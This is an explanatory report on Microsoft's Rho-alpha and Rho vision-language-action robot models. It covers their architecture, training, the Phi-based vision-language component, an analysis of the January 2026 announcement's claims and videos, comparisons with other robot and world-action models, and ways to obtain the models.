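# Rho-alpha, Microsoft's first robot model built on Phi: how it is made, taught, tested and obtained

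## What Rho-alpha is and how a robot model turns instructions into movement

Rho-alpha is an AI model that turns plain-language commands into movements for two-armed robots. Microsoft Research announced it on 21 January 2026 as its first robotics model derived from Phi, Microsoft's family of fairly small language and vision models. Rho-alpha uses touch sensing as well as the usual cameras, for jobs where sight is not enough. TechTalks' *Microsoft’s new Rho-alpha model brings tactile sensing to robotics* (2026) gives the example of inserting a plug behind a desk. In September 2026 the same research effort published Rho, a family of robot models that do not use touch. Anyone can download their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Microsoft has described how Rho works in detail but has only outlined how Rho-alpha works.

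*Advancing AI for the physical world*, Microsoft's announcement of Rho-alpha, compares the model with assembly-line robots, which have done well for decades because their work is predictable. An engineer programs a factory arm to go to one set of coordinates, close its gripper (a two-fingered clamp), lift, and go to another set. This works as long as the part arrives in the same place every time. If the part is five centimetres off, the gripper misses it unless the engineer has added sensors and rules for that case.

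A robot can learn a task from demonstrations instead of following a list of coordinates. Each demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task through the robot, usually by steering its arms remotely (teleoperation). The recording contains the camera images, the arm positions and the person's commands. A neural network then learns from these recordings to respond to similar images and positions with the commands the person gave.

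*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a well-known system of this kind built for under $20,000. The operator moves a pair of small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy the motion joint by joint. The system records 50 times a second and stores the leader's joint positions as the action, not the follower's. When a gripper presses against something, the follower lags behind the leader, and the size of the gap reflects how hard the operator was pushing. The robot learned jobs such as slotting in a battery from 50 demonstrations per task, about ten minutes of data, with 80–90% success, using arms that are accurate only to 5–8 millimetres.

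### One command, from camera to gripper

In one of Microsoft's release videos for Rho-alpha, a robot carries out the command "Push the green button with the right gripper". The button is on BusyBox, a test box with buttons, switches, sliders, a knob and wires. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (Fortier, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) introduced the box to test whether robot models can operate controls that differ from the ones they trained on. Rho-alpha's exact control loop is not public, but *Rho* (Bagaria, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for Rho and reports the same kind of button task on a YAM Box, a portable robot with two six-jointed arms.

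Rho's input includes three camera images (one from a fixed camera and one from each wrist), the words of the command, and the current position and orientation of both grippers. Roboticists call this last input proprioception, after the sense that tells a person where their hand is when their eyes are shut. The robot can compute it from its joint angles, without using the cameras.

The images and words go into a vision-language model (VLM), a network that ordinarily produces text from such input. One part of it converts patches of each image into lists of numbers, and another translates those into the format that the language model uses for words, so that it can process both together. Because a VLM has trained on huge numbers of images with captions and questions, it can already connect the words "green button" with the right patch of an image. In Rho, the VLM's intermediate results go to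 a smaller network, the action expert, before the VLM produces any text. The action expert combines these results with the proprioceptive reading and generates movements by a method called flow matching.

Rho-alpha as a whole is a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to systems that take images and instructions and directly generate control commands, which excludes models that only choose the next skill from a ready-made set.

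The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted all at once. For each moment in the chunk, Rho gives every arm ten numbers: three for how far the gripper should shift, six for its orientation and one for how wide it should open. For the green button, most of the left arm's numbers should keep it still. In Rho's pretraining configuration, a chunk covers about one second and has room for 50 movements. The YAM Box takes 30 commands a second, so about 30 of the 50 slots hold real movements and the rest are padding.

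The robot executes only part of each chunk. With the pretraining configuration's setting, it executes 25 movements, which would take a little over 0.8 seconds on a YAM Box. It then discards the rest and takes new images and a new proprioceptive reading, and the model predicts a new chunk. The setting is adjustable; for one simulated benchmark, Bagaria and colleagues had Rho predict 32 movements and execute 16.

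This loop does not store the button's location. If someone nudges the box while the arm is moving, the next set of images shows the box in its new place, and the next chunk can direct the arm there. Until those images arrive, the arm's movement is based on the old ones.

Chunks cause that delay, but they also give errors fewer chances to build up. A network that imitates people makes small errors, and each one puts the robot in a position slightly unlike anything in the demonstrations, which makes the next prediction a bit worse. Zhao and colleagues adapted the idea of chunking from psychology to reduce how often this can happen. In a 15-second task at 30 commands a second, executing 25 movements per prediction reduces the number of predictions, each made from a new observation, from 450 to 18.

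Chunks also help with the pauses people make during demonstrations. A network that predicts only the next movement from the current image can't determine when a pause should end. If the pause falls inside a chunk, the network learns to predict the pause's length as part of that chunk.

### Why a second arm makes it harder

Rho-alpha and Rho are both designed for bimanual manipulation, which means handling objects with two coordinated arms. A robot can press a button with one arm, but flipping a BusyBox switch takes enough force that one arm must hold the box in place while the other flips it.

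In *Stabilize to Act* (Grannen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), each robot arm takes seven numbers per command, so a pair takes fourteen. If each number could have only ten values, one arm would have ten million possible commands and two arms would have a hundred trillion. A larger set of possible commands requires more demonstrations, even though no learning method tries them all, and demonstrations with two arms are harder to collect. Steering both arms at once often requires special hardware or a second operator, and the recording is useful only if both arms did the right thing at the same time.

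Grannen and colleagues dealt with this by giving each arm a fixed role: a stabilizing arm holds one point of the object still while an acting arm does the task. A separate network detects from the images when the hold has to move, much as a fork moves along a steak while the knife cuts. This makes the acting arm's task close to a one-arm problem, and people can record its demonstrations with one arm. With 20 demonstrations, the system succeeded in 76.9% of trials across four tasks, which included zipping jackets and cutting vegetables. It succeeded in 52.7% of trials with unfamiliar objects of the same general kind.

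Fixed roles do not suit tasks such as lifting a tray level, which requires both arms to move together. Rho has no fixed roles built in. A single chunk contains the movements of both arms, and any division of labour has to come from the demonstrations. In one task that Bagaria and colleagues used, one arm steadies a power strip while the other pulls out an adapter, turns it and plugs it into a second strip. If the steadying arm slips, the other arm's planned movements are wrong too, even if the model has learned them well.

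### Why robots have so little to learn from

The web already held enormous quantities of text and images when people began training models on them, but it had no comparable supply of robot demonstrations. Someone has to make each demonstration, usually with a physical robot and in real time.

*OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest robot manipulation datasets at 100,000 to 1 million examples. The vision and language networks it builds on had probably learned from trillions of tokens, which are fragments of words or patches of images. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, to their knowledge by far the largest robot learning experiment up to then. One person steering a robot for 2,000 hours a year would need five years to record that much, not counting the time spent putting objects back.

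Web data alone cannot fill the gap. Kawaharazuka and colleagues point out that captioned images contain no motor commands, while robot recordings often have little variety of language or cover a narrow set of tasks. Matching data becomes even scarcer with each added sense, such as touch. Abhishek Gupta of the University of Washington, who works with Microsoft on simulated demonstrations, says that teleoperation is impractical or impossible in many settings.

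Robots also differ in their bodies, arms, grippers, cameras and control conventions. Roboticists call each such combination an embodiment, and a command recorded on one embodiment may be meaningless on another. In Black and colleagues' own data, commands for the seven robot configurations ranged from 7 to 17 numbers, so the researchers padded the shorter ones with zeros to train one model on all of them. Padding makes the data fit the network but gives the model no information about how far a new arm can reach.

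Bagaria and colleagues therefore spread Rho's learning over several stages, so that the demonstrations of the final task have less to teach.

- **Pretraining** covers many tasks on more than a dozen embodiments, mixed with questions about images.
- **Midtraining** covers many tasks on one embodiment, so that the model learns that robot's reach, cameras and controls.
- **Finetuning** uses only demonstrations of the target tasks, between about 100 and 2,000 of them in the experiments on physical robots.
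- **Correction** comes after that: a person takes over when the robot goes wrong, and a small network inside the model learns from the corrected movements.

Microsoft says it trained Rho-alpha on physical demonstrations, simulated tasks and questions about web images. At the time of the announcement, the company was still working on getting the model to learn from people's feedback during use.

### From RT-2 to π0

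Before 2023, engineers who wanted to use a language model's knowledge in a robot mostly used the model as a planner. It split a request into steps, and separate controllers carried out each step without drawing on what the model had learned from the web. In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the web-trained model issue the movement commands itself, and they named this kind of system a vision-language-action model.

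Brohan and colleagues wrote RT-2's movements as text. Each command consists of three numbers for the gripper's shift, three for its rotation, one for how far it opens, and a signal to stop. They divided the range of each continuous number into 256 equal bins and replaced each value with its bin number. In their example, the string "128 91 241" gives the shift along three axes, and 128 is about the middle of the range. A VLM that can write a caption can also write that string, so the network needed no new parts. They then trained it on web data and robot demonstrations together. Collecting the demonstrations had taken 13 robots and 17 months in an office kitchen.

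In about 6,000 trials, some of the web knowledge carried over to the robot's actions. RT-2 could place an object next to a particular number or icon, although the robot data contained no such instruction, and one version that reasoned in words first could pick out a rock as a makeshift hammer. Its physical skills stayed within what the demonstrations had covered. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters (weights), ran on remote servers and produced only one to three commands a second, while a YAM Box takes 30.

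RT-2 was also closed to outsiders. In June 2024 Kim and colleagues released OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 970,000 demonstrations, and published its weights and training code. They reported a success rate 16.5 percentage points above that of RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter relative of RT-2, across 29 tasks. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) instead says the two models perform equally well. That would still be a good result for a model about an eighth of the size, and OpenVLA ran on a single consumer graphics card at about six commands a second. But it still wrote its movements as text, in 256 bins, one movement at a time.

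In October 2024, Black and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0, which outputs continuous numbers instead of bins. It joins a 3-billion-parameter VLM to a 300-million-parameter action expert, which produces these numbers in chunks of 50 for robots that take up to 50 commands a second. Octo, a much smaller open model from earlier that year, also outputs continuous chunks but is not built on a pretrained VLM.

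π0 did better than both OpenVLA and Octo on five tasks, including folding a shirt and bagging groceries, even when its training was cut short to make the comparison fairer. π0's developers ran the test, with ten trials per task, and acknowledged that their data mixture was very difficult for OpenVLA. OpenVLA also struggled partly because its design did not allow it to output chunks.

π0 also came with an argument about the order of training. Careful demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model that learns only from them never learns to recover from one, while a model that learns only from messy demonstrations works messily. Black and colleagues used the broad, uneven data first and the careful data afterwards. Rho has the same general outline: a pretrained VLM, a separate action expert that outputs continuous chunks, and broad training before narrow.

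## What Microsoft announced, what it has released, and how to get it

Microsoft announced Rho-alpha on 21 January 2026 on a single web page with a short description of the model and ten videos. The page has no success rates and no comparison with other models. Its claims cover both what Rho-alpha could already do and what Microsoft was still working on.

### The announcement, claim by claim

Microsoft's central claim is that Rho-alpha can control two arms from plain-language commands. Andrey Kolobov, a research manager at Microsoft Research, told TechTalks that the team chose two arms because a second arm makes the robot faster and more robust in jobs such as folding laundry, packaging food and assembly, even where one arm could manage. TechTalks also reported limits that are not in the announcement. Rho-alpha controls only the arms and grippers, so it cannot drive a robot's wheeled base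 or move a humanoid's body. Its training data came mostly from two-finger grippers, and a robot with suction cups or many-fingered hands would need extra data.

Microsoft wrote that Rho-alpha was "currently under evaluation on dual-arm setups and humanoid robots", but did not name the humanoid or give any results from it. Rho-alpha could move a humanoid's arms, but another system would have to keep the robot upright and walk it to the table.

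Microsoft said that Rho-alpha already had a sense of touch. Kolobov said that the model receives a continuous reading of the forces at the gripper's fingertips. But the announcement lists "force" separately, as a sense Microsoft was still working to add, and doesn't explain the difference. Microsoft may have meant sensors in the wrist or joints that measure the load on the whole arm, which roboticists often call "force sensing".

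Learning from people's feedback was also unfinished, at least according to the version of the announcement now online. Microsoft's descriptions of this ability differ enough that this report examines them more closely below.

In the announcement, Microsoft said organizations could apply immediately to a Research Early Access Program. It also said a technical description would follow "in the coming months" and that Rho-alpha would come to Microsoft Foundry, its cloud service for building with AI models, "at a later date". Microsoft wanted to give robot manufacturers, integrators (firms that install robots for other companies) and end-users tools to train and keep adapting their own cloud-hosted models with their own data.

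TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils first robotics model targeted at boosting physical AI* cautioned that the effectiveness of these design choices "remains under evaluation". The announcement gave no figures and the main evidence was the videos, so an outsider could not have said much more.

### Nine commands on video

Nine of the ten videos have a caption with the command that the robot received. Six of them show the BusyBox, the test box of switches and wires:

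- "Push the green button with the right gripper"
- "Pull out the red wire"
- "Flip the top switch on"
- "Turn the knob to position 5"
- "Rotate the BusyBox clockwise"
- "Move the top slider to position 2"

There is one clip for each of the six kinds of BusyBox task on which Bagaria and colleagues later tested Rho. Some commands specify less than others. The button command specifies which gripper to use, but the slider command does not, so the model has to choose an arm and the right slider, then stop at the second of five positions. The knob has six positions, and the cameras may not have a clear view of it. Rotating the whole box takes both arms.

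The other three videos show a pair of UR5e arms, made by the Danish company Universal Robots, with touch sensors fitted. In one, the robot places a tray in a toolbox and closes the lid. In another, it takes the tray out and puts it on a table. In the third, it is told to insert a power plug into the lowest socket of a surge protector. The right arm has trouble inserting it, and a person guides the arm in real time, as Microsoft disclosed under the video. According to eWEEK's *Microsoft Debuts Rho-alpha Robotics Model for Next Phase of ‘Physical AI’* (2026), this intervention suggests that robots in practical use may need people to step in on difficult cases.

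The tenth video shows a humanoid robot and has no command.

All nine captioned videos run at real speed, so a viewer can judge how fast the robot works. They also show that the robot did each task at least once, though it had help with the plug insertion. They are weak evidence of reliability because Microsoft chose which clips to publish, so they cannot show how often the robot fails. The file names include the word "Selects", film editors' term for the takes they keep, and the clip numbers run from 1 to 13, with four missing. Almost every company picks its best footage, and there is nothing improper about doing so.

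A later test shows roughly how weak the January video is as evidence of reliability. In September, Bagaria and colleagues had three models pack a toolbox on a two-armed robot, a task much like the one in the video. Rho completed the task in 46.7% of trials, and the weakest of the three, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, in 16.7%. If each attempt is independent, a model that succeeds 16.7% of the time has about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a video of that success could look as good as one from a model that almost never fails.

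The videos also don't show whether touch helped. Microsoft added touch for jobs like plugging something in, but the robot got stuck in the only clip of that task. It might have done worse without the touch sensors. Testing this would require many runs with the sensors on and many with them off, and the announcement contains no such comparison.

It is also unclear from the videos and the announcement whether Rho-alpha had been trained on BusyBox tasks before it was filmed. Bagaria and colleagues finetuned Rho on about 2,000 demonstrations of BusyBox tasks before testing it on the box. If Rho-alpha had similar training, the six clips show it repeating tasks it had learned, with the box in a somewhat different position. The clips would be far more impressive if it had no such training.

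### Could Rho-alpha already learn from corrections?

The plug video shows a person correcting the robot, but not the robot learning from the correction. To show that, Microsoft would have needed a second clip of the robot inserting the plug by itself after training on the correction. Microsoft's written statements don't settle whether the robot learned, because they are inconsistent.

In the current version of its announcement, last modified on 26 January, Microsoft wrote that "we are working toward enabling Rho-alpha to continually improve during deployment". Microsoft's *Rho-Alpha*, a page on an Azure site that survives in a copy from 1 February, states instead that "our work enables Rho-alpha to continually improve during deployment". The Azure text is otherwise nearly the same as parts of the announcement, except that it also states outright that Rho-alpha can keep learning from corrections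 while the robot is operating. The matching sentence in the announcement describes this only as something the team was focused on making possible.

Some press coverage suggests that Microsoft may have published the stronger claim and then toned it down. On the day of the announcement, The Robot Report's *Microsoft Research reveals Rho-alpha vision-language-action model for robots* (2026) reported that, according to Microsoft, Rho-alpha "can continually improve" with people's feedback. This was probably not just a careless paraphrase, since the article correctly described force sensing as work in progress. Turing Post also reported on 21 January that the model learned from corrections after deployment. Both outlets may well have worked from a text like the one on the Azure page.

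The dates don't prove an edit, though. eWEEK's article of 22 January has the softer wording, "working toward enabling", so unless eWEEK revised the article later, that wording was public four days before Microsoft last modified the announcement. Microsoft may have changed the page within about a day of publishing it, or it may have used two versions from the start, one for the research site and one for Azure and the press. The announcement's public data lists 60 saved revisions but not their text, so only a copy of the page from 21 January could settle the question.

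The softer claim is safer to rely on, because it is on the research group's own page and Microsoft published no measurements to support the stronger one. The Azure wording still became stronger. In a version of *Rho-Alpha* stored in July 2026, Microsoft wrote that the model "learns continually from human teleoperation feedback during deployment" and could adapt to new tasks "without an explicit retraining cycle". In January, TechTalks had reported only that the system could collect corrections and update the model at regular intervals. Microsoft eventually published measurements in September, but they show Rho improving after people corrected it and are not evidence about Rho-alpha.

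### What came out in September 2026

The technical report appeared about eight months after the announcement. It describes Rho, and Microsoft released several things with it:

- **Rho-base** is the general model as it stands after pretraining, with about 5 billion parameters.
- **Rho-YAM-Box, Rho-UR-AI-Trainer and Rho-FR3-Duo** are copies of Rho-base, each midtrained for one two-armed robot. The YAM Box is common in research labs. The UR AI Trainer is becoming a standard setup for industrial work with two arms, and both labs and industry use the FR3 Duo, made by the company Franka.
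- **The code** lets users finetune the models on their own tasks and train them on corrections.
- **The BusyBox dataset** contains the roughly 2,000 demonstrations that Bagaria and colleagues used to finetune Rho for the BusyBox test.

The weights and the dataset are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, and the code is on GitHub.

This is much more than Microsoft had shared about Rho-alpha, but it isn't everything that went into Rho. An outside team can download and modify Rho-base, but cannot repeat its training exactly from public data, because the training data included proprietary demonstrations recorded on physical robots. "Open-weight" models are often released this way, which is why many people avoid calling them open source.

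The released models are also starting points for further training. Bagaria and colleagues note that the robot-specific versions were trained on no more than 15 hours of demonstrations per task on average, which they consider generally too little for success rates above 90% on long tasks that need precision. A lab that wants Rho-YAM-Box to sort screws should expect to record demonstrations of that task first. A lab with a different robot would have to start from Rho-base and would probably need more data.

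### Is Rho the finished version of Rho-alpha?

The names suggest that Rho-alpha was an early version of Rho, because "alpha" is a common label for an early test version of software. Kolobov, who spoke for Rho-alpha in January, is also Rho's project lead. Both models use a vision-language model from the Phi family with an action expert attached, and both learned partly from robots simulated in Nvidia's Isaac Sim software. Rho's September tests include tasks similar to Rho-alpha's, involving the BusyBox, a toolbox and a plug.

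But Bagaria and colleagues introduce Rho as a model family in its own right and do not mention Rho-alpha in their abstract, introduction or discussion of future work. Rho also lacks touch, the main thing that set Rho-alpha apart, though the team lists it as future work.

When Bagaria and colleagues began training Rho on robot data, they gave its action expert, the part that generates movements, random starting weights. It therefore inherited nothing that Rho-alpha's action expert had learned, so Rho is not simply Rho-alpha with the touch input removed. The two models could still share a vision-language part, since both got theirs from Phi, but Microsoft has not described Rho-alpha's in enough detail to tell.

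The same group probably built a second model using what it had learned from the first. If so, the September report shows how this team approaches the problem, and many of the design choices it describes may also apply to Rho-alpha. The report's success rates do not apply to Rho-alpha, because a version with touch could perform better or worse than Rho. Neither the announcement nor the Rho report gives a success rate for Rho-alpha.

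### Three ways to get a model

Microsoft has offered three routes, two of them to Rho-alpha and one to Rho.

| Route | Model | Who it is for | What the user gets | Terms and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research Early Access Program | Rho-alpha, with touch | Organizations that want to evaluate it on their own robots | A chance to experiment with the model and influence Microsoft's tools | No public licence terms, price or hardware list in the announcement |
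| Microsoft Foundry | Rho-alpha, with touch | Not specified | Promised in January for "a later date"; an Azure page later added a "Try" button | No licence terms, price or hardware list on the Azure page |
| Download | Rho, without touch | Anyone | Weights for four models, code and the BusyBox dataset | Licences to check item by item; versions ready for three robots |

Organizations can "express interest" in the early access program through an online form, but this does not guarantee a place. The announcement does not specify what participants receive, which could be the weights, access to a model on Microsoft's servers or a joint project with the researchers. The program is still the most direct route for a company that specifically needs touch sensing. Such a company would benefit from asking early which touch sensors Rho-alpha supports, because the announcement does not name the ones in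 the videos.

As of December 2026, it is unclear whether Microsoft has released Rho-alpha on Foundry as promised. By mid-June 2026, Microsoft's *Rho-Alpha* page on the Azure site had a button labelled "Try on Microsoft Foundry". The same page still called Rho-alpha an "early-access research model", which suggests that access may still have been limited. The button might open a working model, or only a catalogue entry or another sign-up form. Anyone planning a project around Foundry should first confirm that they can deploy Rho-alpha there.

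The remaining route, the download, is the only one for which Microsoft has said what the user receives. Bagaria and colleagues wrote that they released the models for research and for "practical industrial use cases", so they clearly expect companies to use them. But neither that statement nor the ability to download the weights by itself gives a company the right to sell a product built on them. The weights, code and dataset can each carry different terms, so a company should read the licence for each before building on it.

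Rho has about 5.2 billion parameters, with 4.68 billion in its vision-language part and 542 million in its action expert. At 16 bits each, the precision used in training, the weights take up a little over 10 gigabytes of memory, and the model needs some more to run. Finetuning takes far more. For one set of simulated experiments, Bagaria and colleagues adapted their models on four Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. For a small lab, the robot may well be the larger obstacle, since the robot-specific versions are useful mainly to someone who already owns one of the three robots.

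Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) has a similar name but no connection to Microsoft's models. Reka, an AI company, released a research preview of the 19-billion-parameter model on 5 October 2026, a few weeks after Microsoft released Rho. Rho-1 can produce robot actions as well as text, images and video, so anyone searching for Microsoft's weights by name could easily mistake it for part of the same family.

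## Building the vision and language part from a Phi model

Phi-Phy, the vision-language model inside Rho, holds 4.68 billion of Rho's 5.2 billion parameters. Before Rho trains on robot demonstrations, everything it has learned about words and objects is in Phi-Phy. Microsoft made Phi-Phy from Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, a model with about 15 billion parameters that answers questions about images.

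### The Phi family's bet on small models

Phi's developers aim to make small models that perform as well as larger ones by choosing and cleaning the training data carefully and training the models in stages. Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft started the family in 2023. Phi-4, a language model, followed in 2024. Phi-4-Reasoning, which works through problems in writing before it answers, came out in 2025. In *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) describe how they added vision to Phi-4-Reasoning.

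Microsoft trained the model on about 200 billion tokens of images and text, while rivals such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 3 were trained on more than 1 trillion. The 200 billion figure excludes Phi-4's own training on 400 billion unique tokens (not counting repeats), so the model's total training was much larger.

Most of the image data came from public datasets, which contained a surprising number of mistakes. The team spent five to ten minutes looking through samples from each dataset before deciding what to do with it. If the questions were good but some answers were wrong, the team had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, write new answers. If only the images were good, the team kept them and generated captions or simple questions for them.

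The team first trained only the projector, a small network that connects the image encoder to the language model, because it was the only part that started with random weights. Then they trained the whole model on about 63 million examples with one image each, and finally on about 3 million that covered long documents, several images at once and safety.

In Aneja and colleagues' own tests, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, about half the size of their Phi model, scored higher on eight of ten benchmarks when both had the same limit on answer length. The Phi model got reasonably close with much less image training, which is useful to a team that has to train its own model. But the results don't show that curated data works better than a larger amount of data.

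### Why size matters more for a robot

Delay matters more in a robot than in a chatbot, because a robot that is slow to predict its next chunk of actions keeps moving based on old images. If someone slides a box across the table at 20 centimetres a second, every tenth of a second of delay puts the box another two centimetres from where the cameras last recorded it.

The VLM also has to share a computer with the action expert. At 16 bits per parameter, a 15-billion-parameter model takes about 30 gigabytes of memory, and Phi-Phy takes a little over 9. A remote server can hold a bigger model, but the largest version of RT-2, which ran on one, was slow.

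A chatbot sometimes gets better answers by writing out its reasoning first, as Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B does for maths problems. But every extra word takes time, which makes this less practical for a robot.

### Distilling a smaller model

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a training example pairs a picture of a power strip with the sentence "The plug goes into the socket". Ordinary training treats "socket" as the only right answer for the last word. A teacher might give "socket" a probability of 70%, "outlet" 25% and "cup" almost nothing. The student is trained to match all of these probabilities, so it also learns that "outlet" is a plausible answer. In a simpler version, the teacher generates answers and the student trains on them like any other text.

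Bagaria and colleagues state that they distilled Phi-Phy from Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B but do not describe how. They may have used either of these methods or another one. Aneja and colleagues had already trained a 5-billion-parameter version of their model for experiments, and three of them (Michael Harrison, Neel Joshi and Eduardo Salinas) later worked on Phi-Phy. That version and Phi-Phy are close in size, but Microsoft has not said whether one came from the other.

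The teacher and the student both join a ready-made image encoder to a ready-made language model. Aneja and colleagues decided against training a single network on image patches and words together from the start because that takes much more data, memory and computing.

### One camera image, step by step

On its way through Phi-Phy, a single camera image goes through these steps:

1. The software shrinks the image to fit a square of 256 by 256 pixels and pads whatever is left over. A frame of 640 by 480, for example, becomes 256 by 192 with 64 blank rows.
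2. It divides the square into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 patches. Each patch is 768 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 256 pixels.
3. The image encoder, a 428-million-parameter network from Google called SigLIP 2, turns each patch into 1,152 numbers. These depend on the rest of the image too, so a patch of green plastic can register as part of a button.
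4. The two-layer projector converts each set of 1,152 numbers into 3,072, the format that the language model uses for words. The image is now 256 visual tokens.
5. The decoder, which is the language model itself, takes in the visual tokens and the words of the command. It has 32 layers, and each one updates every token with information from the tokens before it. This is how the words "green button" and the right part of the image come together.

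With three cameras, the decoder receives 768 visual tokens, compared with perhaps ten for the command. The action expert takes its input from the output of layer 14. Going by the published dimensions, each layer has about 113 million parameters, so the 18 later layers hold around 2 billion, more than 40% of Phi-Phy. The robot doesn't need these layers to move, but they are useful during training, when Phi-Phy has to answer questions about images in words.

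Phi-Phy can handle up to 3,600 tokens per image, enough for a full 1280-by-720 frame, but Rho uses the minimum, which loses a lot of detail. If the fixed camera's view is a metre wide, each pixel covers about 4 millimetres of the table and each patch about 6 centimetres, so a small screw might be two or three pixels long. The wrist cameras help because they get much closer.

When Aneja and colleagues raised the limit on visual tokens in their 5-billion-parameter test model from 2,048 to 3,600, its score for finding tiny items on high-resolution screens rose from 9.2% to 17.5%, while its scores on two easier tests fell slightly. Using more tokens takes much more computation, because the work of comparing them with each other grows with the square of their number. Three cameras at 3,600 tokens each would produce 14 times as many visual tokens as Rho uses and require nearly 200 times as many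 comparisons.

### Questions about space, counting and change

The teacher's training data covers charts, documents, maths and computer screens well but has little on where physical objects are in relation to each other. Bagaria and colleagues therefore added data for Phi-Phy. About 6 million of its 100 million training records come from three sources:

- public datasets for robotics, with tasks such as pointing to an object or to a free space beside it
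- existing single-image questions, reworked so that the model has to point, count or read text across several images
- computer-generated charts and screens, where the model has to find what changed or which image is the odd one out

Examples include "How many boats in all images?", "What changed between these screenshots?" and "Mark the 'Support' link in each image." To mark an item, the teacher model gives the item's position across and down the image as two numbers between 0 and 1. A robot model also needs to locate things, although Rho never outputs such a point when it moves.

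Screenshots are useful even for a robot model because the program that draws a screen has an exact record of what it changed, so the answers are right and nobody has to write them. Comparing several images also helps prepare the model to receive three camera views at once. Another 30 million records cover general captions, whether an object is present, and pointing, much of it on computer screens.

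Bagaria and colleagues put the new records into the VLM's own training mixture, whereas other groups often train a finished VLM further on robotics questions.

They did not test whether the 6 million records help, which would require training a second Phi-Phy without those records and then training both versions as robot models. They did find that mixing image questions into the later robot training helped, but that is a separate step. The closest evidence comes from Aneja and colleagues, who added 400,000 records about locating items on screens to their small test model's training data. Its score on that skill rose from 48.2% to 60.0%. Targeted data probably also helps a small Phi model locate objects on a table, but nobody has measured how much.

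### Why not start from a video model?

All the added data is still images. Phi-Phy may be able to recognise a mug and locate its handle, but it has never trained on footage of a mug tipping over. Rho has to learn that kind of physical behaviour from robot demonstrations, which are scarce.

A model that generates video has an advantage here because it has learned to predict how scenes change from one frame to the next. Roboticists call a robot model built on a video generator a world-action model (WAM). *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes one called DreamZero, which starts with noise and gradually turns it into the next stretch of video and the movements that go with it. After the robot has moved, real camera images replace the generated ones in the model's memory so that errors don't accumulate. The paper reports that in its developers' tests on physical robots,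 DreamZero generalized to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as leading VLAs.

The drawback is the time it takes to generate video. The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports that DreamZero makes about seven predictions a second, while traditional robot controllers make around fifty. The comparison is a little unfair to DreamZero because each of its predictions contains several movements. However, its video model is also large, with 14 billion parameters, three times as many as Phi-Phy.

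In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in simulation. They disturbed the tasks in seven ways, such as by moving the camera, changing the light or adding clutter. The main VLM-based model was π0.5, the successor to π0. They left out DreamZero, partly because retraining it would have cost too much. The scores below are success rates, first on the ordinary tasks and then overall on the benchmark with disturbances.

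| Model | Built on | One arm | Two arms | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLM | 96.9%, 85.7% | 78.4%, 58.6% | 63 ms |
| GE-Act | Video model | 94.4%, 80.3% | Not tested | 300 ms |
| Cosmos-Policy | Video model | 98.5%, 82.2% | Not tested | 390 ms |
| LingBot-VA | Video model | Not tested | 92.1%, 74.2% | 5,230 ms |

The video-based LingBot-VA beat π0.5 on tasks with two arms, which is the setup Rho is for, but most of its lead has little to do with coping better with change. It led by 13.7 points with no disturbance and by an average of about 16 points across the seven disturbances. When the camera moved, it did worse than π0.5 (28.9% against 45.6%).

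Speed is a bigger problem. LingBot-VA got those scores with settings that take 5.2 seconds to produce 32 movements. A simulator can be paused for that long, but a physical robot running at 30 commands a second would finish the 32 movements in about one second, so it would stand still for roughly four seconds out of every five. LingBot-VA has faster settings for physical robots, which take 480 milliseconds, but Zhang and colleagues did not report its benchmark scores with them.

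The comparison is also not tightly controlled. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested models as their developers had released them, each with different training data, so the effect of the starting model is hard to separate from the effect of the data. Their best evidence for video is probably Cosmos-Policy. Its only robot training was on demonstrations of the test tasks, yet it came within 3.5 points of π0.5, which had learned from a large and varied mix of robot and web data.

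More recent results have not settled the question. *OpenWAM* (2026) found no substantial overall gap between the two approaches. Video-based models did better in conditions similar to their training data, and VLM-based models did better in unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what advocates of video models would expect. A month later, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported a video-based model that scored 87.8% on the one-arm benchmark with disturbances, 2.1 points above π0.5.

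Video-based models are getting faster, too. The one in *ResWAM* (2026) takes 92 milliseconds per prediction. This isn't directly comparable to the 63 milliseconds for π0.5, because timings depend heavily on hardware and settings. Cosmos-Policy, for example, took 1,124 milliseconds in *ResWAM*'s tests and 390 in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Developers can also combine the approaches. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) found that robot models built on standard VLMs consistently improved when they also learned to predict the future. *W2A* (2026) uses a video model only as a teacher during training, so the robot avoids the delay of running it. Microsoft could in principle do something similar with Phi-Phy.

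Bagaria and colleagues chose a VLM because there were few controlled comparisons between VLMs and video models, and because they could distill a suitable VLM from Phi. The second reason is partly convenience, but the choice looks sensible. Evidence since then shows no consistent accuracy advantage for video models, and a VLM was the safer option for speed. The team expects future Rho models to use video models as the technology matures, and one member, Jianlong Fu, has worked on video-based versions of Rho that were still under evaluation in September 2026.

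### The Phi model inside Rho-alpha

Much less is known about the VLM in Rho-alpha. In its announcement, Microsoft did not say which version or size of Phi model it started from. The words "Phi series" there link to a product page for the whole Phi family.

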